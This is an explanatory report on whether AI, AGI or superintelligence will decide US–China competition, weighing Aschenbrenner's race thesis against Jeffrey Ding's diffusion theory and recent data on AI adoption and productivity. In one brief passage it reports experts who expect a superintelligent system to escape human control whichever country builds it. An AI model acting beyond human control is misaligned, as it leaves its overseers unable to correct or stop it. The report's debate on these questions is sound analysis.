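# Will AI Decide US–China Competition? The Case That It Will, and the Doubts About AGI and Superintelligence

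## What is claimed and what is doubted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the main fields in which the United States and China compete. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's leading AI models, and both governments treat the technology as a national priority. American officials, heads of AI companies and policy analysts often describe the competition as a race. Some of them believe that AI will be the most consequential technology of the century and that whichever country leads in it will gain a decisive, perhaps permanent, advantage. This belief now affects American policy on chip exports, regulation and diplomacy with Beijing. Its critics differ widely in how much they expect from AI.

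Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest version of the claim in 2024. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects a lead of one to three years to matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991, and if AI progress turns sudden, he thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used more conventional language, writing in its *2024 Report to Congress* that the country with a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

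These statements differ in strength. Only Aschenbrenner claims that the winner would gain outright dominance. Trump did not specify what the winner would gain, and a country can tip the balance of power without being able to dictate to others.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Writers draw the line between the two in different places. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to be able to pursue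 complex goals on its own over long periods. The definition matters because AGI in the loosest sense could arrive without changing much between states, whereas AGI in the Commission's strictest sense would already be the technology whose consequences are disputed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, a researcher who examined the idea for Convergence Analysis, points out that advocates of a race seldom use the phrase. Aschenbrenner speaks of economic and military advantage, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of "robust military superiority". Mateusz equates these with decisive strategic advantage a little too quickly, because a country can have military superiority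 without being able to dominate the world. Amodei calls the outcome he hopes for an "eternal 1991", in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes. In 1991 the United States had military superiority over every other country, but Moscow still had a nuclear arsenal that Washington could not remove.

### How the claim entered policy

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to lead the world in the field by 2030. The following year the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The executive director's letter in the commission's *Final Report* (2021) gives its mission as maintaining the American advantage. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls limiting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Washington partly relaxed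 them in 2025 by clearing the second most powerful chip from Nvidia, the leading supplier, for export, according to the Turkish outlet Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*.

For most of this period, talk of an AI race could mean ordinary economic rivalry. Mateusz dates the change to 2024, when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays and the Commission made its best-known proposal. All twelve commissioners voted for a report whose leading recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, the top priority class in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios, in *US-China commission pushes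 race to AGI* (2025), that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and cited the space race and the Apollo programme.

The proposal rested on thin evidence about China. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose critique Mateusz relates, found that the commissioners cited nothing to show that Beijing meant to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Their summary of Chinese military AI lists autonomous unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and cognitive warfare, which are specific applications rather than AGI. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that a year later the Commission put its recommendation on the race in advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it renewed the proposal.

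The Trump administration describes AI competition as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) hailed "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". The plan called for removing regulations that slow American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) records that Trump signed an order against differing state laws in December 2025. The aim of keeping the lead has support in both parties, as Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) reported from a congressional hearing.

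Trump made his "whoever wins" remark on 13 September 2026 and repeated it in a post the next day. Amodei had urged the industry on 12 September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, warned against "malicious competition", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Before his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

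### The six steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage, and that some other actor is racing too. The assumption about decisive advantage combines several claims. When these are separated, the strong claim about the United States and China needs six steps.

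1. AI raises national power. It has to strengthen the economy, the science and the armed forces of the country that uses it, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. (A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.)
2. AGI arrives soon and superintelligence follows. If they are many decades away, today's lead tells us little about who will have them first.
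3. A lead compounds. The leader's AI systems speed up its own AI research, or its faster growth pays for more chips and power stations, and the gap widens.
4. The rival cannot copy the lead in time. Theft, published research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, all have to work more slowly than the leader advances. So does distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.
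5. The lead converts into power over the rival. China has nuclear weapons, so the leader must be able to coerce or disarm a state that can retaliate.
6. China is trying for the same thing. The size of the prize does not depend on this, but the urgency does.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 26% chance. These figures are only an illustration, and the steps are far from independent. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI systems, would make several of them more likely at once. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, once AI systems do most of the research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the country with the better systems also improves faster,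 and even a small gap grows. Superintelligence would then come soon after AGI, and a rival a few months behind would have little time to copy anything. Much of the strong claim therefore depends on whether AI research can speed itself up in this way.

In his most extreme scenario, Aschenbrenner suggests that the earliest superintelligent systems might be enough to decide the competition before anyone has deployed them across the economy, for example by hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces. He is less confident than his conclusions suggest that the United States can prevent copying. He considers security at American laboratories so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, and match American capabilities. He forecasts that somebody will dominate, but thinks the United States still has to secure victory. He assumes a full Chinese effort for planning purposes,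 but admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

The claim also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues identify a group of experts who expect the same rapid progress but deny that such a system can be controlled. They think humanity would lose control of it whichever country built it, so neither government would gain an advantage.

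### "Most consequential" and "decisive"

A technology can be the most consequential of its age without deciding a contest between great powers. Electricity transformed every industrial economy, and countries that used it well grew richer and better armed than those that did not, but none of them could keep it from the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly that, unless AI gives one country a decisive strategic advantage, the race has no finish, just as there is no race for GDP. Countries that are behind can still catch up, and together they can resist domination.

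Nuclear weapons are a harder comparison, because being first with them did matter. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, uses them to argue against decisive advantage. He says China is behind the United States in AI, "but not by years", and that the United States, which lost its monopoly on the bomb, may not keep one on superintelligence either. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replies that the importance of being first depends on the kind of conflict. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but coming second made less difference in the Cold War. The US–China relationship looks more like the Cold War, with nuclear weapons on both sides. Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI to overcome nuclear deterrence, and he predicts an advantage great enough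 to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

Another objection, from Mateusz, is that much greater power often fails to produce control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. These cases are evidence against the idea of remaking China in an American image, but weaker evidence against narrower aims such as disarming a rival or halting its AI programme, which a state could do without governing the rival's population.

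### Who accepts which steps

The debate has roughly three camps. One expects AI to reach a threshold that decides the competition, another expects a long contest over adoption, and the third thinks talk of AGI is exaggerated. The table simplifies these views, and many people hedge between them.

| Step | Decisive threshold | Long contest over adoption | AGI talk inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises national power | Yes | Yes, through wide use | Yes, but slowly |
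| AGI and superintelligence arrive soon | Yes | Left open | No |
| A lead compounds | Yes, through AI research | Partly, through use and industrial data | No |
| The rival cannot copy it in time | Only if laboratories prevent theft | No | No |
| The lead gives power over the rival | Yes | An advantage, short of domination | No |
| China is trying for the same thing | Assumed | China mainly seeks adoption | No common view |

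Aschenbrenner belongs in the left column. So does the Commission's position in 2024, because a crash programme to acquire AGI makes most sense if arriving first brings a lasting reward. The Commission's later work fits less neatly. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from its research working group, traces a Chinese advantage to data from AI at work in factories. It warns that even successful controls on compute, the processing power for training and running AI, may not prevent that advantage. Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, made a similar point about AI in robots and other machines. In remarks to Reuters carried by Habertürk, he said that a deployment gap with China was growing and compounding. In that argument the lead still compounds, but it comes from adoption, and China holds it.

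The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the best-known theorist of the adoption contest, argues that general-purpose technologies shift power more through diffusion, their spread among users across an economy, than through who invents them. Michael Horowitz and Colin Kahl, both scholars and former Pentagon officials, also emphasise how well governments, companies and armed forces adopt AI. People in this camp can accept that AGI may come soon, but they doubt that it would stay in one country's hands or that having it would be enough to decide the competition. Wang, for example, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". In the passage Roggeveen quotes, he recommends producing more electricity, reviving the manufacturing base and having companies learn to use AI.

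Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI will cross a sudden threshold and describe it as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to work through. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, will not lead to AGI by themselves. In the survey by Amadori and colleagues, the category closest to these views is the "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. Some of them expect only partial automation and others expect AI to replace nearly all human labour, but both groups doubt that AI will produce a military technology that would let one country prevail over all others.

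## How general-purpose technologies have changed the balance between states

The first of the six steps, that AI raises national power, can be tested against history. Steam engines, electricity and computers each spread through whole economies, and each time some states gained power relative to others, or people expected them to. This history applies to the United States and China only if AI is also a general-purpose technology.

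### The three criteria

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that is widely used, keeps improving and leads to complementary inventions, meaning new products and methods in the industries that adopt it.

The benefits of general-purpose technologies come late because they depend on complementary inventions. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who sees the US–China contest as one of adoption, gives the example of electricity in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a 2023 interview. Steam-powered factories had one central engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only when owners rearranged the floor and gave each machine its own power source. Factories also needed utilities with central generating stations, which depended on steam turbines.

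AI has an unusually wide range of uses. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding compares it with electric vehicles. AI helps that industry predict maintenance and estimate energy demand, but better electric vehicles do nothing for AI. This criterion is about how many kinds of work AI suits, which is easier to establish than how much of that work it does now. It is also hard to dispute that AI has improved so far, since current models solve programming and mathematics problems that 2023 models could not. Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving for decades, as computers did.

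The evidence on complementary inventions is thinner. A 2025 OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) appears to meet all three criteria. But the evidence is early, and the paper predicts that large productivity gains will come later, notably through further inventions that AI prompts.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a Federal Reserve paper, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were still installing it. Once most buyers had it, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer effect because people kept inventing new uses for it. The compound microscope made research more efficient, and Baily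 and colleagues call such tools "inventions of methods of invention". They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have usually absorbed revolutionary technologies slowly. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, still found the timing and size of the economic effects highly uncertain.

### Two theories of technological leadership

Political scientists have usually explained the link between technology and power by *leading sectors*, a few new and fast-growing industries. In this theory, the state that monopolises innovation in these industries earns the profits and becomes the strongest economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes Daniel Drezner, an international relations scholar at Tufts University, who summarised the historical route to hegemony as "a near-monopoly on innovation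 in leading sectors". Much of the talk about an AI race follows the same logic, treating AI as a leading sector, as cotton and chemicals once were.

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against this. Ding observes that one country can hardly keep to itself all the innovations in a technology as broad as electricity or computing. The large gains come from using the technology in nearly every sector, which takes decades. A country that spreads it through its economy faster than its rivals therefore has higher productivity growth for a long time. It ends up with a large, efficient economy, which Ding regards as the basis of great-power status. He told ChinaTalk that economic power is the most "fungible" kind because a state can convert it into military strength and prestige.

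A country's ability to do this depends on its engineering skills. Ding calls the relevant institutions "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can apply a technology someone else invented. These engineers fill staff shortages and keep the firms that develop the technology and the firms that apply it informed of each other's needs. New technologies have often required a new discipline, first mechanical engineering, then electrical engineering, then computer science. A government that followed the leading-sector theory would instead fund elite research and star inventors, and would try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

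Under Ding's theory, a country that starts late can still win if it spreads a technology through its economy faster. Suppose that country A begins adopting a technology in year 0 and extends it to another 2 percentage points of its economy each year, while country B begins in year 5 but adds 4 points a year. B starts 10 points behind and catches up in year 10, when both are at 20%. By year 25, B has reached 80% and A 50%. B's accumulated benefit overtakes A's later than its adoption does, around year 17, if each point of adoption is worth the same amount every year.

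Real adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and level off, so the straight lines are a simplification. The example also assumes that B can obtain the technology in year 5 and that A cannot use its early lead to stop B. The strong claim about AI contradicts both assumptions. If A could disarm B in year 8, when A leads by only 16% to 12%, adoption in year 25 would not matter.

### Three industrial revolutions

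Ding compares the theories in three historical contests. The table gives what each theory leads one to expect and the result.

| Contest | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against France and the Netherlands, about 1780–1840 | Britain wins early, through cotton and iron | Britain wins slowly, through machinery in many industries | Britain led, and growth rose decades after the famous inventions |
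| The United States and Germany against Britain, about 1870–1914 | Germany's lead in chemicals gives it the advantage | The United States wins through machine tools and standard parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| Japan against the United States, 1980s and 1990s | Japan wins through semiconductors and consumer electronics | The United States stays ahead through wider use of computers | Japan's productivity growth stalled |

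Both theories predict that Britain would win the first contest, so only the timing and source of its growth can distinguish between them. British cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. Yet Ding's book, as reported in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review in the IMF's magazine, attributes only a small part of the later rise in productivity, industrial output and income per head to textiles. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the textile machines appeared. Ding explains this rise by the gradual spread of iron machinery and the factory system. Besides James Watt, Britain had machinists and early mechanical engineers who were more technically literate on average than their foreign counterparts, and many could attend night lectures at mechanics'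 institutes.

In the second contest, Germany had the better scientists and exported the most advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy in both size and efficiency. Ding mainly credits interchangeable manufacturing, which means making each part so precisely that any copy fits. American firms used this method, and the machine tools it required, to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. They also applied basic chemical processes in more industries than the Germans did. Land-grant universities, which Congress had endowed to teach practical subjects, trained mechanical engineers across the country. Electricity contributed late because, as Wellisz notes, industry did not electrify widely until decades after the generator appeared in 1871.

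Japan's challenge is the most useful case, because the leading-sector theory clearly predicts the wrong winner. Henry Kissinger warned that Japan's strength in high technology would turn into military power, and in a poll in the late 1980s more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. Japan reached about 90% of the American level of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding finds that Japanese productivity growth kept pace with the American rate in the sectors that made information technology but lagged far behind in those that used it intensively. He blames a shortage of software engineers. Japan had excellent computer science departments at a few universities, whereas the United States had many institutions teaching the subject and a steady supply of immigrants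 to study and work in the field.

Ding also uses statistics from a larger group of countries to test whether those with a broader base of software-engineering skills computerised more widely. This test doesn't rely on the three famous episodes, but it covers only half of the theory. A correlation between skills and computer use supports the claim that skills drive adoption. It cannot show that adoption decides which country leads, because most countries in such a sample were never candidates for world leadership. The theory still depends on the historical cases for that claim.

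### China's diffusion deficit

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them across the economy. Ding (2024) had applied this distinction to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, which first appeared in 2023. Most assessments of scientific and technological power count research spending, leading scientists and heavily cited patents, and China does well on those measures. Ding finds that China does much worse at diffusion and concludes that it is "far from being an S&T [science and technology] superpower".

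Two older cases support the distinction. In the late nineteenth century, the United States trailed Europe in frontier science but was very good at putting new methods to use. The Soviet Union had the opposite problem after the Second World War. It trained more scientists and engineers than its rivals and launched Sputnik, but a 1969 CIA report judged that it lacked the processes that spread innovations quickly through market economies. Soviet planners could not get computers into ordinary enterprises across the country, and productivity stagnated.

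Soon after ChatGPT's release, an essay in China Leadership Monitor found a significant "AI implementation gap" in China, citing the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of people with practical AI skills. Ding adds a political reason. He thinks central direction works for high-speed rail, which a state can plan and build, but much less well for a general-purpose technology, because thousands of small and medium-sized firms have to find their own uses for it. He expects China to adopt AI less effectively the more it returns to development led by the Communist Party.

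Ding has not withdrawn this view. In October 2025 the journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of the book and his response in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Ding writes in the response that the United States is well placed to win the contest to diffuse AI. The book's reasons are American advantages in software-engineering training, adoption by companies and the general use of information technology.

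Ding's finding of a Chinese diffusion deficit may be out of date. Much of the evidence predates China's recent turn to open-weight models, which any firm can adopt without training its own, and the host of Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* asked Ding whether they were helping to close the deficit. Researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission come close to the opposite conclusion from his in their work on factory data, which traces a Chinese advantage to AI already in use in China's factories. Ding can partly answer them with the case of Japan in the 1980s, when strength in a few exceptional sectors led foreign observers to overlook weakness in the rest. But manufacturing makes up a much larger share of the economy in China than in the United States, so a Chinese lead in factories would be harder to dismiss as an exception. Current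 data on adoption can do more to settle the question than further study of the Japanese case.

### Objections to the theory

Three industrial revolutions are very few cases, and the countries involved differed in much besides their use of technology. David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, thinks population explains Japan's failure better than computers do. He gives Japan 130 million people in the 1990s and the United States 350 million, so he calculates that Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the US economy. (His American figure is too high. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which still implies twice the income per head.) Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform, which left it with annual growth of 0.97% between 1990 and 2019. He thinks China is different because it has four times the American population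 and so needs only a quarter of the American income per head to match the US economy.

Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a populous but poor state must spend much of its output on welfare and domestic security. He adds that Japan came close. In the first half of the 1990s, its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American figure and its total output reached 71%, compared with about 65% for China now. The two Japanese figures must come from different ways of converting currencies, because a country with half the population and 85% of the income per head would have an economy only about 43% as large. On that measure, Japan never came close to overtaking the United States in size, so much of Kang's objection stands. But the objection does not explain why Japanese productivity fell behind in the sectors that used computers and kept pace in those that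 made them. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the stall, but it is not obvious that either these policies or population would produce that pattern.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. In another review in Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether technology spreads because a state already has geopolitical ambitions, and whether wars cause it to spread. They also want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. Otherwise, one can call a country's training system a success simply because a technology spread there. Ding admits that the institutions have changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, but says they still serve to widen the base of engineering knowledge. This describes the past fairly, but it gives governments and forecasters little to measure beforehand.

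In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that the book does not offer a complete explanation of Britain's rise, only an account of how technology brought it about if technology was the driving force. A reader can accept that account and still think that coal, colonies or political institutions mattered more than technology.

Drezner now accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can be sure which new technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Ding responds by pointing to a measure by the economist Sergio Petralia, which counts how many different technical classes are covered by the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. A broad technology should show up in many classes long before it shows up in productivity figures. Drezner also notes that if diffusion takes decades,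 a change in the ranking of states begins long before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

Wei and Solingen object that Ding treats each country's adoption mainly as a product of its own schools and firms, although countries also depend on foreign platforms, standards and suppliers. If American export controls on chips work well enough, China could lack the chips to use AI at scale, however many engineers it trains.

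The theory also applies less to security than some of its admirers suggest. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2023, Ding (2023) confined his argument to long-run economic competition and said that it had less bearing on other ways states use science and technology to gain influence. That September, he repeated this reservation in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI and national security (Ding 2023). He and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies also change armed forces broadly and late, and that they most help militaries backed by a strong industrial base. But someone could accept everything Ding writes about steam and electricity and still expect superintelligence to decide the competition through a sudden technical breakthrough.

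The hardest objection to the theory is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to do research and engineering. The OECD's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024) treats AI as a potential general-purpose technology but distinguishes it by its capacity for autonomy and self-improvement. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers and could become the main driver of its own spread. Ding's response in the same journal does not address this question. In the ChinaTalk interview, Ding noted that many machine-learning experts expected high-level machine intelligence by 2035, and contrasted this with the four or five decades that earlier breakthroughs often needed. His host, Jordan Schneider, thought the delay might be shorter this time because the United States already has an integrated national economy and a venture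 capital industry looking for such opportunities.

Ding's explanation of who wins centers on the supply of people who can adapt a technology to a particular factory, hospital or office. If AI systems could do most of that work, a country short of engineers could run more AI instead, and chips and electricity would matter more than universities. But a shortage of engineers was not the only thing that slowed earlier technologies. Electricity's spread also depended on owners rearranging their factories. When Schneider described how ironworkers resisted the change to steel, Ding told ChinaTalk that a general-purpose technology meets the same obstacles in every industry it affects, including people's wish to protect their status and existing skills. Even if AI designs a better factory, an owner has to want it and someone has to build it. These obstacles would probably slow AI's effect on the wider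 economy even if research itself became very fast. They would protect a rival much less if the first important use of the new research were a weapon or a cyberattack, which needs no nationwide adoption.

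## How much AI has raised output so far

If AI adds to national power mainly through wide use, as Ding expects, the first thing to measure is how many firms and people use it, and the second is how much more they produce with it.

### Who uses AI

The best American figures on firms' use of AI come from the Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to be using it within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, put the share at 22% by July, as firms had expected.

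Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026) gives 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. Individual use is wider still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work.

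The Census Bureau's figures on AI use before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the older, narrower question, 3.7% of firms reported using AI in autumn 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Part of the apparent rise since then comes from the new wording.

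China's headline figure is the number of people who use generative AI, which reached more than 700 million, over half the population, by the end of June 2026, according to an official report covered in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The total is an estimate, and China Innovation Watch says it includes anyone who has used such a product in the previous six months, so someone who asked a chatbot one question in March counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that 76% of users ask it questions, while 32.5%, or roughly 230 million people, use it for work summaries, minutes or slides.

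Surveys of Chinese companies report high rates of AI use. Accenture found that 46% of the companies it surveyed used generative AI at scale (China Daily, 2025). A year earlier, the software company SAS had reported that over 80% of Chinese business leaders used it (Gordon, 2024, *Over 80% of China's businesses already use generative AI*). Neither figure is comparable with the Census Bureau's 22%, because consultancies' samples produce much higher numbers wherever the surveys are done. In McKinsey's international survey, nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations used AI regularly, about four times the Census share (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

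These sources show that Chinese consumers have taken to AI, but they aren't enough to rank the two countries' firms. Computer code allows a fairer comparison because researchers can apply the same test to programmers everywhere. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, "a modest and shrinking lead" over other countries.

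### From code to finished software

Programming is the most advanced use of generative AI, and researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. They used usage records to identify when each developer adopted autocomplete, then agents that write code alongside the developer, then agents that finish a task alone. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all the tools.

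| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling numbers to human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code adds little without extra human attention. For illustration, if code and human effort matter equally at some stage and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

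The gain shrank again once the software reached the public. In three of four app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study also did not cover software that companies write for themselves, and there may be a lot of it. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools.

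*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain inside one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per head within a year, and they came close in April 2026, the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice, to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest statistical controls. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers undid changes no more often than before, so the extra code was apparently no worse.

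The company placed no limit on its engineers' AI use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. The company also set its target in pull requests, which are in the middle of the table above. If the pattern Demirer and colleagues found holds at this company too, a doubling of pull requests means a much smaller increase in finished products.

### From firms to the whole economy

Outside software, most evidence on how AI affects firms comes from asking managers. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps of work) rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. But the share who credited AI with any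 contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%, and the share who reported a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit stayed at about 6%.

Productivity can rise while profits stay flat, because when all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition can pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of it. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with large gains already spreading through business, because early adopters should then be reporting higher profits until their rivals catch up.

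AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources, and the figure is uncertain because reports in August had put it at little more than $40 billion. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source. If both reports are right, customers worldwide are paying the two companies at an annual rate of about $135 billion, less than half a per cent of American GDP. Customers evidently expect AI to be worth the price. The output they get from it may be worth far more than they pay or, while they are still experimenting, less.

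American productivity is growing at a healthy rate, but nobody can say how much of that is due to AI. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures swing widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement is real, but it began three years before ChatGPT was released and spans a pandemic.

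The recent timing does not support an AI explanation either. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports the latest official revisions, which show US productivity growth falling from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI adoption rose. This is weak evidence against an AI effect, because the business cycle can easily move productivity growth by a percentage point from one year to the next, enough to hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a point.

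Evidence on output is much thinner for China. The national statistics bureau surveyed 200 manufacturers in the city of Hefei, and Wei (2026) describes AI's results there as marked. But Hefei has given the AI industry heavy official support, so its factories are a poor guide to the rest of the country.

### Acemoglu's equation

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ enormously. Haskel and Corrado cite a range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The best-known low forecast is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He starts from Hulten's theorem, which holds that making one part of the economy more efficient raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 5% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.5%. For AI this gives:

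**productivity gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI is profitable × average cost saving**

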